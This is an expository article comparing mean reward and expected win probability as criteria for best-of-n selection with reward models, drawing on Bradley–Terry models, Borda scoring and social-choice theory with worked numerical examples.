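# Ranking candidates by expected win probability or by mean reward when a reward model does the selecting

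## Two ways to score a candidate

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores the response's quality. Developers use these scores when training a language model, to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. They also use them after training, when the language model writes several candidate responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

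A reward model can be used to select the candidate with the highest mean reward, which is its average score, or the one with the highest expected win probability, which is how often it would outscore other responses. With a single score for each candidate on one prompt, both criteria rank the candidates in the same order. The rankings can differ when we average over several sources of scores, such as annotators who disagree or multiple reward models.

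The usual filter is best-of-n sampling. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe it, one draws n responses from a reference policy, ranks them with a reward function and keeps the highest. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses; the reference policy is the model that supplies the candidates.) For a prompt $x$ and candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the method returns

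$$y^* = \arg\max_{i} \; r(x, y_i),$$

where $r$ is the reward model. The language model itself stays as it was, a point that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes in his textbook treatment; best-of-n spends extra computation at the moment of answering, and related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products. The price is n full responses for every one that the user reads. There is also a risk, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title, point out: if the reward model has flaws, a larger n makes it easier to find a response that scores well because of them.

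### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons, since people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

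To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. It makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%.

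Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a small component that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters so that the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. They minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the dataset. This loss is large when the rejected response outscores the chosen one and falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. The method is logistic regression applied to the difference between two responses.

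The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction. A reward of 0.7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt, such as 0.5.

The formula also ties the probabilities of different pairs together. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then under Bradley–Terry A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. (The odds multiply: 1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.778.) Real annotators' preferences need not follow this rule. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences determine the scores even less precisely. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) assumes only that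 people prefer whichever response has the higher true reward. Preference judgments then fix the reward only up to a monotone transformation, so any change to the scale that keeps the order fits the judgments equally well. This matters for everything that follows because an average, unlike a ranking, depends on the spacing of the scores.

### Mean reward and expected win probability

Fix one prompt, and write $r_c(y)$ for the score of candidate $y$ in context $c$. A context is whatever one averages the score over. It might be a particular annotator, an objective such as helpfulness, or one reward model out of several. The mean reward of a candidate is its average score over contexts:

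$$M(y) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\, r_c(y) \,\big].$$

Expected win probability needs a further ingredient, a comparison set $Q$ against which to count wins. This can be the batch of candidates that the language model has just written, or the whole distribution of responses that the reference policy could write. Then

$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r_c(y) > r_c(z)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r_c(y) = r_c(z)\}\Big].$$

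$W(y)$ is the average result of comparing $y$ with an opponent drawn at random from the comparison set, in a context also drawn at random. Whichever has the higher score in that context wins. A win for $y$ counts 1, a tie one half and a loss 0, so $W(y)$ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the scores.

This quantity has several names. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) call it the calibrated reward in *InfAlign*, and define it for a single reward model, with a policy's own responses as the comparison set. They note that it resembles the cumulative distribution function of the score, except in how it treats ties. It is a percentile, so a calibrated reward of 0.9 means that the candidate outscores about 90% of what the policy would write for that prompt.

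The same idea is much older in voting theory. Under the Borda rule, named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, every voter ranks all the alternatives, and an alternative earns a point for each rival that a voter places below it. Dividing its total by the number of voters and the number of alternatives gives $W(y)$ with all alternatives weighted equally, apart from how ties and an alternative's comparison with itself are handled. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to language models by defining the Borda score of a response as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response.

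### Four responses to one prompt

In a worked example from Lambert's book, a reward model scores four responses to a prompt at 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With one reward model and one prompt, there is only one context, so each response's mean reward is its score. To compute win probabilities, we compare each response with all four, weighted equally, and count its comparison with itself as a tie. The last column replaces all-or-nothing wins with the Bradley–Terry probability of a win, averaged over the same four opponents.

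| Response | Mean reward | Expected win probability | Average Bradley–Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.519 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.469 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.445 |

The top response beats three opponents and ties with itself, so it scores 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. All three columns rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-n returns the same response with any of them.

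This does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose that $y$ scores higher than $y'$. Every opponent that $y'$ beats, $y$ beats as well, so $y$ cannot have the lower win probability. With a single score, $W$ is an increasing function of $r$, and the gap between the two candidates is

$$W(y) - W(y') = Q(\text{scores strictly between}) + \tfrac12\, Q(\text{scores equal to } r(y)) + \tfrac12\, Q(\text{scores equal to } r(y')).$$

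No term on the right can be negative, so win probability never reverses the order given by reward. All the terms can be zero, for instance when both candidates beat every opponent, and then the candidates tie on win probability even though their rewards differ. Such ties can't occur if the candidates themselves belong to the comparison set, as in the table. They also can't occur in the Bradley–Terry version, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing.

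The two criteria space the responses differently. By reward, the first response leads the third by 0.2, and the second leads the fourth by 0.1. By win probability, both leads are 0.25. If the first response had scored 70 instead of 0.7, its mean reward would be a hundred times larger, but its win probability would still be 0.875. The spacing doesn't affect the choice among these four responses. It matters when one adds up scores from different places, because the size of each lead affects a sum of rewards but not a sum of wins.

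### Where the averaging comes in

Annotators with different tastes are the best-studied case. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families, the paper's illustrative figure, and that each of them values other content 1 point more than the grant information, while each low-income user values the grant information 10 points more. The grant information is then ahead by 1.2 points on average, but the other content wins 80% of head-to-head comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income hidden context because it influences the comparisons but is not an input to the reward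 model. A reward model trained on such data has to merge the two groups into one score before any selection starts, and under ideal conditions it does so by Borda count.

Objectives can play the same role as people. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which many researchers use to train reward models, annotators compared responses for helpfulness, and in another they compared them for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous request may score very high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness, so its overall rank depends on whether one averages the scores or the wins.

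Developers also average over reward models on purpose. Liu and colleagues describe ensembles, which use the mean score of several models so that one model's errors have less effect. If one model's scores run from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, the mean reward will depend mostly on the first model. Counting wins instead gives each model the same weight in every comparison.

A response answers only one prompt, so nobody can average its score over several. But the two scoring methods can disagree when one ranks responses to different prompts in a single list, or averages a whole system's results. Lambert's example continues with four more prompts of four responses each. The best response to the fifth prompt scores 0.6, while the runner-up on the third scores 0.7. The runner-up ranks higher by raw reward, but its win probability within its own prompt is 0.625, against 0.875 for the best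 response to the fifth. Since annotators compared responses only within a prompt, the training data provide little evidence about which order to trust.

### Ranking a candidate and judging a method

Both criteria so far apply to a single response. Papers on alignment more often report a win rate, which measures how often responses from a policy or selection method beat responses from another policy, usually the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues show that the win rate of one policy over another is the average calibrated reward of the first policy's responses, when rewards are calibrated against the second policy's responses.

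One can calculate the win rate of best-of-n without knowing anything about the responses. If the n candidates are compared with one fresh response from the reference policy, all n + 1 come from the same distribution. The fresh response is therefore the highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 4 that is 80%. Gui and colleagues derive this figure assuming that no two responses share a score, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound. The result holds even for a useless reward model, as long as the same model selects the response and decides which response wins. It measures how strongly the method selects, not whether people would like the result, so Balashankar and colleagues use a separate judge in their experiments.

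A method can return different responses to the same prompt, so scoring it requires an average, and the two criteria can disagree even with one prompt and one reward model. For example, using the four responses in the table, one method might return the 0.7 response half the time and the 0.2 response half the time, while another returns the 0.5 response 60% of the time and the 0.3 response 40% of the time. The first method has the higher mean reward (0.45 versus 0.42), but the second has the higher win rate (52.5% versus 50%). The criteria disagree because mean reward depends on the spacing between the rewards, while win rate depends only on their order. Gui and colleagues prefer the win rate because, if preference judgments determine the reward only up to a monotone transformation, a method's mean reward depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

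Zhang and Ranganath make a stronger claim for the win rate. They set two requirements for any evaluation of a generative model. For a single prompt, response and opponent, the score should rise with the probability that people prefer the response. Across many of each, the evaluation should weight every case by how often it occurs. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both requirements are averages of $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability of preference and $h$ is a strictly increasing function. This average is the ordinary win rate if $h(P) = P$, but it is the mean reward minus a constant if $h$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Mean reward can therefore meet the requirements too, so preferring the ordinary win rate needs another reason, such as doubt about whether Bradley–Terry describes the people who made the comparisons.

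## When the two rankings agree and when they differ

The two rankings can order two responses to the same prompt differently only if the responses are scored in several contexts and which one scores higher depends on the context. For now, let the scores be people's true valuations, without reward-model error. Let $u_c(y)$ be the utility of response $y$ in context $c$, and let $U(y) = \mathbb{E}_c[u_c(y)]$ be its mean utility. $W(y)$ is defined as before, with utilities in place of reward-model scores.

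With one response added to the college-admissions example, the two rankings put the responses in opposite orders. Response A explains the Pell Grant, B covers other content, and C gives half its space to each. High-income users have 80% of the weight and low-income users have 20%.

| Response | Utility, high-income (80%) | Utility, low-income (20%) | Mean utility | Win probability against the other two |
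|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A beats both rivals among low-income users and neither among high-income users, so its win probability is 0.2. C beats one of its two rivals in each group, which gives 0.5. Mean utility ranks the responses A, C, B, and win probability ranks them B, C, A. (These figures leave out a response's comparison with itself. Counting it as a tie gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 for A, B and C, and the order stays the same.)

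### Averaging utilities and averaging percentiles

An identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove shows where the reversal comes from. Take $m$ alternatives with equal weight, and let $O_c(y,z)$ be the result of comparing $y$ with $z$ in context $c$, scored as before. The expected win probability averages these results over opponents and contexts, and the order of the two averages makes no difference:

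$$W(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \mathbb{E}_c\big[O_c(y,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} O_c(y,z)\Big].$$

Now hold the context fixed and look at the inner average on the right. It is the share of alternatives with a lower utility than $y$ in that context, plus half the share with an equal utility. As a function of the utility level $x$, this is

$$F_c(x) = \tfrac12\big[\text{share with } u_c(z) < x\big] + \tfrac12\big[\text{share with } u_c(z) \le x\big],$$

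the cumulative distribution function of utilities in context $c$, adjusted for ties. The two criteria are therefore

$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[F_c(u_c(y))\big], \qquad U(y) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[u_c(y)\big].$$

The mean and the win score both average over the same contexts with the same weights. The mean averages the utilities directly, while the win score first converts each utility into a percentile within its context.

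Since $F_c$ never decreases, a response that every context places above another ranks higher on both criteria, provided that both are in the comparison set. When contexts disagree, the outcome depends on how much $F_c$ widens or narrows each gap. A leads B by 10 points among low-income users, and B leads A by 1 point among high-income users. Converting to percentiles turns each lead into the full distance from bottom to top. If the low-income gap were $s$ points instead of 10, with C still halfway, A's mean utility would be $0.2s$, which exceeds B's 0.8 when $s > 4$. A's win probability would stay at 0.2 for every positive $s$.

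In a large comparison set, the conversion is often steeper in the middle of the range than at the ends. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that $F_c$ has an S shape if the utilities within a context are roughly normally distributed. Raising a response's utility from the average to one standard deviation above it moves the response from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but raising it from two standard deviations above to three moves it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. The win score therefore gives very high and very low utilities less weight than the mean does.

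### Conditions for agreement

The two rankings can agree even when the better response depends on the context. Let $\varepsilon(y) = u_c(y) - U(y)$ be a response's deviation, the amount by which its utility in a random context differs from its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings coincide if the deviations of all the responses are independent and identically distributed. They also require that the difference between two deviations can be arbitrarily close to zero but equals zero with probability 0, a mild condition that uniform and normal distributions satisfy.

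The proof compares how two responses, $y$ with the higher mean and $y'$ with the lower, do against each possible opponent. Against a third response, $y$ has at least as good a chance of winning as $y'$, because its reward has a higher mean and the same distribution of deviations around that mean. If $y$ and $y'$ had equal means, each would beat the other with probability one half. The technical condition ensures that even a small advantage in the mean changes the outcome of some of these contests, so $y$ beats $y'$ more than half the time. Adding up over opponents gives $y$ the higher expected win probability.

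Random error in judgment fits these assumptions well. If an annotator perceives each response's utility with separate, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the deviations are independent and identically distributed. But differences in taste fit the assumptions badly. In the example, A's deviations from its mean are −2 for high-income users and +8 for low-income users, while B's are +0.2 and −0.8. A's deviations are ten times as large as B's and always have the opposite sign.

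The two rankings can differ when the responses' rewards have the same distribution around their means but are not independent. Suppose three equally weighted annotators value one response at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and another at 2, 3 and 1. The means are 2.5 and 2, and each response deviates from its mean by −1, 0 and +1 across the three annotators, in a different order. The second response has the lower mean, but the first two annotators prefer it, so its win probability against the first is two thirds.

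A separate route to agreement runs through the spacing of utilities within each context. If the utilities in every context lie evenly between the same lowest value $l$ and the same highest value $h$, then $F_c$ is a straight line with the same slope everywhere. The win probability against the other alternatives becomes $(U(y) - l)/(h - l)$, which is the mean utility on a different scale. With even spacing but different endpoints, each context has its own straight line:

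$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{u_c(y) - l_c}{h_c - l_c}\right].$$

This is again the mean, after rescaling each context so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. The table is an example because C lies halfway between A and B in both groups. Dividing the low-income utilities by 10 gives means of 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, which equal their win probabilities.

Economists call the rescaled mean relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, define it as the sum of individual utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. It matches the win score only when the values are evenly spaced. Suppose C improves, so that high-income users value it at 0.9 and low-income users at 9. Its rescaled mean is then 0.9, ahead of B's 0.8, and its raw mean of 2.52 is also the highest. Its win probability remains 0.5, because it still beats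 only one rival in each group. Rescaling removes differences in range between contexts but preserves how close C comes to each group's favourite. The win score discards both. Both measures depend on which alternatives are listed, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism can change when someone adds or deletes an option that is worse for everybody.

Noisy choices can also bring the rankings together, but they don't always. So far, the response with the higher utility in a context has always won there. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, let the winner vary according to the Bradley–Terry model. If $L$ is the first option's utility minus the second's in a given context, and $\beta$ measures how sharply choices respond to that difference, the first option's average chance of winning is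 $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\beta L)]$. They point out that this average can fall below one half while the average difference $\mathbb{E}[L]$ is positive, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear. For A against B, $\mathbb{E}[L]$ is 1.2, but with $\beta = 1$, A's chance of winning is only 41.5%.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the same formula gives A a 52.6% chance, and the two criteria agree. Near zero, $\sigma$ is almost a straight line, so when choices are noisy relative to the differences between candidates, how often a candidate wins reflects the size of those differences. Here, high-income users, whose preference is weak, choose B only slightly more often than A, while low-income users choose A about 73% of the time. Above a $\beta$ of about 0.5, the criteria disagree, because both groups choose so consistently that the larger group determines which candidate is more likely to win.

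Halpern and colleagues bound the mean utility lost by always choosing the response with the highest win probability, assuming utilities between 0 and 1 and Bradley–Terry choices. In the worst case, the best available mean utility exceeds that of the chosen response by a factor that grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with $\beta$. In the table, where choices have no noise, the factor is $2.0/0.8 = 2.5$. Part of the worst-case loss comes from the data and would remain under any rule, since no method can guarantee a factor much better than $\beta/2$ when each annotator supplies one comparison.

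### Majorities that agree with the mean

In the table, 80% of users prefer the response with the lower mean utility, so it is tempting to blame the majority for the reversal. With only two responses that would be right, since the win score then amounts to majority rule. With three or more, the two orders can differ even when every majority agrees with the means. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a further example, whose responses are here called J, K and L:

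| Response | Utility | Mean utility | Win probability against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| K | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| L | 2 in every context | 2 | 0.25 |

The contexts in which J has utility 10 all belong to the 90% in which K has utility 3. J beats K in 60% of contexts and also beats L in 60%. K beats L in 90%. All three majorities favour the response with the higher mean, yet K has the highest win probability. It loses narrowly to J, with 40% of the contests, and makes up for this by beating L far more often than J does. (Siththaranjan and colleagues count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, which gives 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33.)

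The win score adds up the margins of victory, while majority rule depends only on whether each result is above or below one half. Here J would win any head-to-head vote, and it has more than twice K's mean utility. Even when most annotators prefer the response with the higher mean in every pairing, the win score may choose a different one.

### Intensity and breadth of support

The mean counts how much each person gains or loses, while the win score counts how many people prefer a response and over how many rivals. The admissions chatbot provides an easy case for the mean, since most users save themselves some irrelevant reading while a minority misses information that could help it pay for college. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that Borda scoring can erase rare but important minority preferences like these. Borda scoring can also dilute a large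 group's strong preference in favour of something many people find acceptable as a second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe a related criticism from voting theory, that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Defenders of the win score can reply that rewarding intensity is risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues present the Pell Grant case as a failure, but they also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. People can also easily exaggerate how strongly they feel. If low-income users really valued A at 3 but reported 10, the true means would be 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and A would rank first only because of the exaggeration. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as a reason to rescale utilities to a common range before adding them,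 so that one agent can't overshadow the others by reporting extremely high values. The win score offers the same protection, including against extreme values from a faulty reward model. However, under Borda scoring, an annotator can still help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last.

Another reply is that the win score does reflect intensity. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that an axiom from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting is too strict. The axiom requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, which excludes all information about the strength of preferences. Maskin relaxes it just enough to admit such information and shows that only the Borda count satisfies the relaxed version together with several other standard axioms. The evidence of intensity is the number of other options a person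 ranks between the two. Someone who ranks one response first and another tenth probably cares more about the choice between them than someone who ranks them fourth and fifth.

The number of responses a user ranks between A and B is a reasonable proxy for strength of preference when the list is long and varied, but a poor one when there are only three responses. Both groups of users place one response between A and B, so by this measure they care equally, although one gap is ten times the other. Dhillon and Mertens relax the same axiom, also to account for intensity, but arrive at relative utilitarianism instead. In their framework, people rank lotteries over the options as well as the options themselves, and choices between lotteries show how far apart the options are. A user who is indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B must place C halfway between them.

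Breadth of support is also different from general acceptability. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group of annotators strongly objects to. K fits this description because no context ranks it last, but B wins even though every low-income user ranks it last. B wins because the other group is four times as large, and C, the actual compromise, comes second. Neither criterion rewards an equal distribution of utility, either. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, and each response wins half of the comparisons. Someone who prefers the first needs a third criterion, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them.

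### Whether utilities can be compared between people

A more basic objection to the mean is that adding different people's utilities may be meaningless. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation establishes whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and Arrow built his theory of voting without such comparisons. Choices between lotteries can show that C lies halfway between A and B for both groups, but not that the low-income gap is ten times the high-income gap. Dividing all the low-income utilities by 10 would change no user's choices but would reverse the ranking by mean utility.

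Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a partial answer. They call a set of utilities comparable when some common unit measures all of them. In their simplest case, one more unit of a particular good raises everyone's utility by exactly 1, whatever else each person has, so a utility difference of 3 equals the value of three units of that good for everyone. Their general definition replaces the good with any consistent rule for changing the state of society step by step, as long as each step adds the same amount to every person's utility. They show that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities, though they do not claim that these utilities measure happiness.

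Several units may qualify. For preferences over lotteries, Caradonna and Raines find that the plain sum of utilities, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities, in different units. Choosing between them then requires a further economic or moral reason, and the choice can change which option is selected. In the table, the plain sum selects A, and relative utilitarianism selects B. Nash welfare selects C, because A and B each leave one group with a utility of 0, which makes their products of utilities 0.

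The win score also makes comparisons between people, even though it never uses the size of a utility. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) quotes a footnote in which Maskin points out that if one person ranks $x$ two places above $y$, two people who rank $y$ one place above $x$ cancel that preference exactly. A step in the ranking therefore counts equally for everyone. For the admissions chatbot, this gives the low-income student's interest in the grant the same weight as a high-income student's mild preference for other content. Someone who knows what is at stake for each group has reason to reject that weighting. Without such knowledge, counting steps equally at least gives no one extra weight for using larger numbers.

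Aiyer and Shao try to recover the missing information from the comparisons. One comparison from each of many users shows only the average chance of winning. If the same user judges the same pair repeatedly, the consistency of the answers indicates how large the difference in utility is for that user. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in mean utility that the ranking must resolve. Existing data rarely include that many repetitions. The public comparison site LM Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that a single known $\beta$ applies to everyone, so that an equal difference in utility makes every user equally consistent. This assumption makes utilities comparable across users, but it also makes a user who simply answers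 more carefully appear to have stronger preferences.

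## What a reward model trained on comparisons has already averaged

When annotators disagree, training merges their preferences into one score before anyone uses the reward model to rank candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, not by mean utility. Under those conditions, a developer who selects the response with the highest score is already choosing by win probability across annotators, even if the selection rule uses only reward.

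### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins, averaged over annotators. Let $r(y)$ be the score that the model learns for $y$, and write $d = r(y) - r(z)$. The average training loss on this pair is

$$-p(y,z)\log\sigma(d) - \big(1-p(y,z)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p(y,z)$, the predicted chance of a win minus the observed one. Raising $r(y)$ changes $d$ for every pair that includes $y$. At the minimum, the prediction errors for those pairs must therefore add up to zero, which gives one equation for each response:

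$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y,z).$$

The model may predict every single pair wrongly, but its predicted wins for each response must add up to the observed total.

Adding one half to both sides for the response's comparison with itself makes the right side $m$ times the Borda score, where $m$ is the number of alternatives. The left side becomes $G(r(y))$, where $G(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every response. Since $G$ is strictly increasing, the learned score and the Borda score rank responses in the same order.

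Here are the results for the three responses in the college-admissions example, where A explains the Pell Grant, B covers other content and C does both:

| Response | Mean utility | Sum of observed win probabilities | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.97 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

B wins 80% of its comparisons with A and 80% of those with C. The model predicts about 87% against A and 73% against C, which have the same sum. Its scores rank the responses in the opposite order from their mean utilities.

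The learned scores can also contradict the majority preference between two candidates. In the example of J, K and L, the model ranks K above J and gives K about a 54% chance of beating J, although K won only 40% of their comparisons.

A single score per response can represent mean utility if the training data contain the utilities themselves. Suppose annotators rate each response and the developer minimises the average of $(r(y) - u_c(y))^2$. The best value of $r(y)$ is then the mean of $u_c(y)$ over contexts, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this regression does not observe the context and merges the annotators, but it recovers the mean because ratings contain the size of each person's preference, while comparisons contain only its direction.

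### The conditions behind the theorem

The derivation requires the loss to have a minimum. If one response wins every comparison, no finite score can match its total, and the loss keeps falling as that score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore allow a penalty on large scores, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$. The penalty adds $\lambda r(y)$ to the left side of each equation, so the predicted and observed totals no longer match exactly. The left side still increases with $r(y)$, which preserves the Borda order.

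The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With a finite number of comparisons, chance can reverse the order of two responses whose Borda scores are close. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that such a near tie can have a large effect on which response a policy returns. If 51% of annotators prefer the first response, their rewards differ by only 0.04, but a policy that maximises reward returns the first every time. A shift of slightly more than one percentage point in the data would make it return the second every time.

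Another assumption is that each response can have any score, independently of the others. But a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. In a simple model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, such as length or politeness, the prediction errors cancel for each feature but not necessarily for each response. Two responses with identical features receive the same score even if their Borda scores differ. What the network averages also depends on what it can infer from its inputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that prompts in the HH-RLHF dataset largely revealed whether annotators had judged helpfulness or harmlessness, so a model could partly infer this context without being given it.

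Finally, the theorem assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random. If some pairs appear more often, their prediction errors count for more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) also covers the case where the developer instead draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution. The scores then follow expected win probability against opponents from that distribution. When the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, different responses face different opponents, and Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the result.

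For J, K and L, the choice of pairs to compare determines which candidate comes first, even though the annotators and their preferences stay the same. If the developer never asks anyone to compare J with L, the model can match the other two win probabilities exactly by placing J 0.41 points above K and K 2.20 points above L. J then comes first, as it does by mean utility. If the developer instead leaves out the comparison of J with K, the model places J 0.41 points above L and K 2.20 points above L, so K comes first.

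### A test with known utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with known utilities. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context is a fair coin toss. An alternative $a$ below 0.8 has utility $a$ however the coin lands. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is $2a$ for heads and 0 for tails. The mean utility is therefore $a$ for every alternative.

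The Borda score rises to 0.9 for alternatives just below 0.8, then drops by half, to 0.45, just above it. An alternative just below 0.8 beats everything beneath it, and on tails it also beats everything above it. An alternative just above 0.8 beats everything beneath it on heads but loses to nearly all of those alternatives on tails. Even $a = 1$, which has the highest mean utility, has a Borda score of only 0.55, the same as $a = 0.45$. The scores from ordinary preference learning agreed closely with the Borda score and diverged from mean utility.

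The same experiment included distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for detecting hidden context. It estimates a distribution of utilities for each alternative instead of one number. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance and is trained so that comparing random draws from two alternatives' distributions reproduces the observed win probabilities. The estimated variance was high for alternatives above 0.8, where utility depends on the coin. A developer could use high variance to find responses whose single score hides disagreement.

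### Pairs that include the best of N responses

Developers often choose pairs in a way that favours good responses. They generate N responses to a prompt, ask a person or another model to pick the best, and pair it with one of the others as the rejected response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. They isolate the effect of sampling by assuming that one true reward determines every choice, with no disagreement or noise.

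The simplest case takes the rejected response from a fresh draw instead of from the same batch. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that $y$ is the chosen response and $p_-(y)$ the probability that it is the rejected one. Since the two draws are independent, the odds that $y$ beats $z$ when they appear together are

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(z)}{p_+(z)\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(z)/p_-(z)}.$$

The logarithm of these odds is a difference between two scores, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The learned score is therefore $\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$ plus a constant for the prompt. Let $F(y)$ be the percentile of $y$ among the language model's responses, written as a fraction. If no single response is likely to appear twice in a batch, then

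$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the score becomes $(N-1)\log\big[F(y)/(1-F(y))\big]$ plus a constant. Both formulas preserve the order of the true rewards, but neither contains their spacing. With N = 4, they assign these score increases to the same improvements in percentile:

| Improvement | Rejected response from a fresh draw | Rejected response from a worst-of-4 batch |
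|---|---|---|
| 10th to 20th percentile | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 0.29 | 7.19 |

A 2-point gap between the scores of two responses may reflect how the developer built the dataset more than how much better one response is. Even without any disagreement, reward models trained on comparisons learn a stretched version of win probability. Averaging the scores of several such models also averages the effects of their different sampling methods.

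In practice, both responses usually come from the same batch, in which case the chosen response always has the higher true reward and every observed win probability is 0 or 1. The model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores, so the final scores depend on how large the developer lets them get. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with bounded scores, the gaps approach those of the independent cases as N grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ if the rejected response is a random one from the batch, and exponentially if it is the worst.

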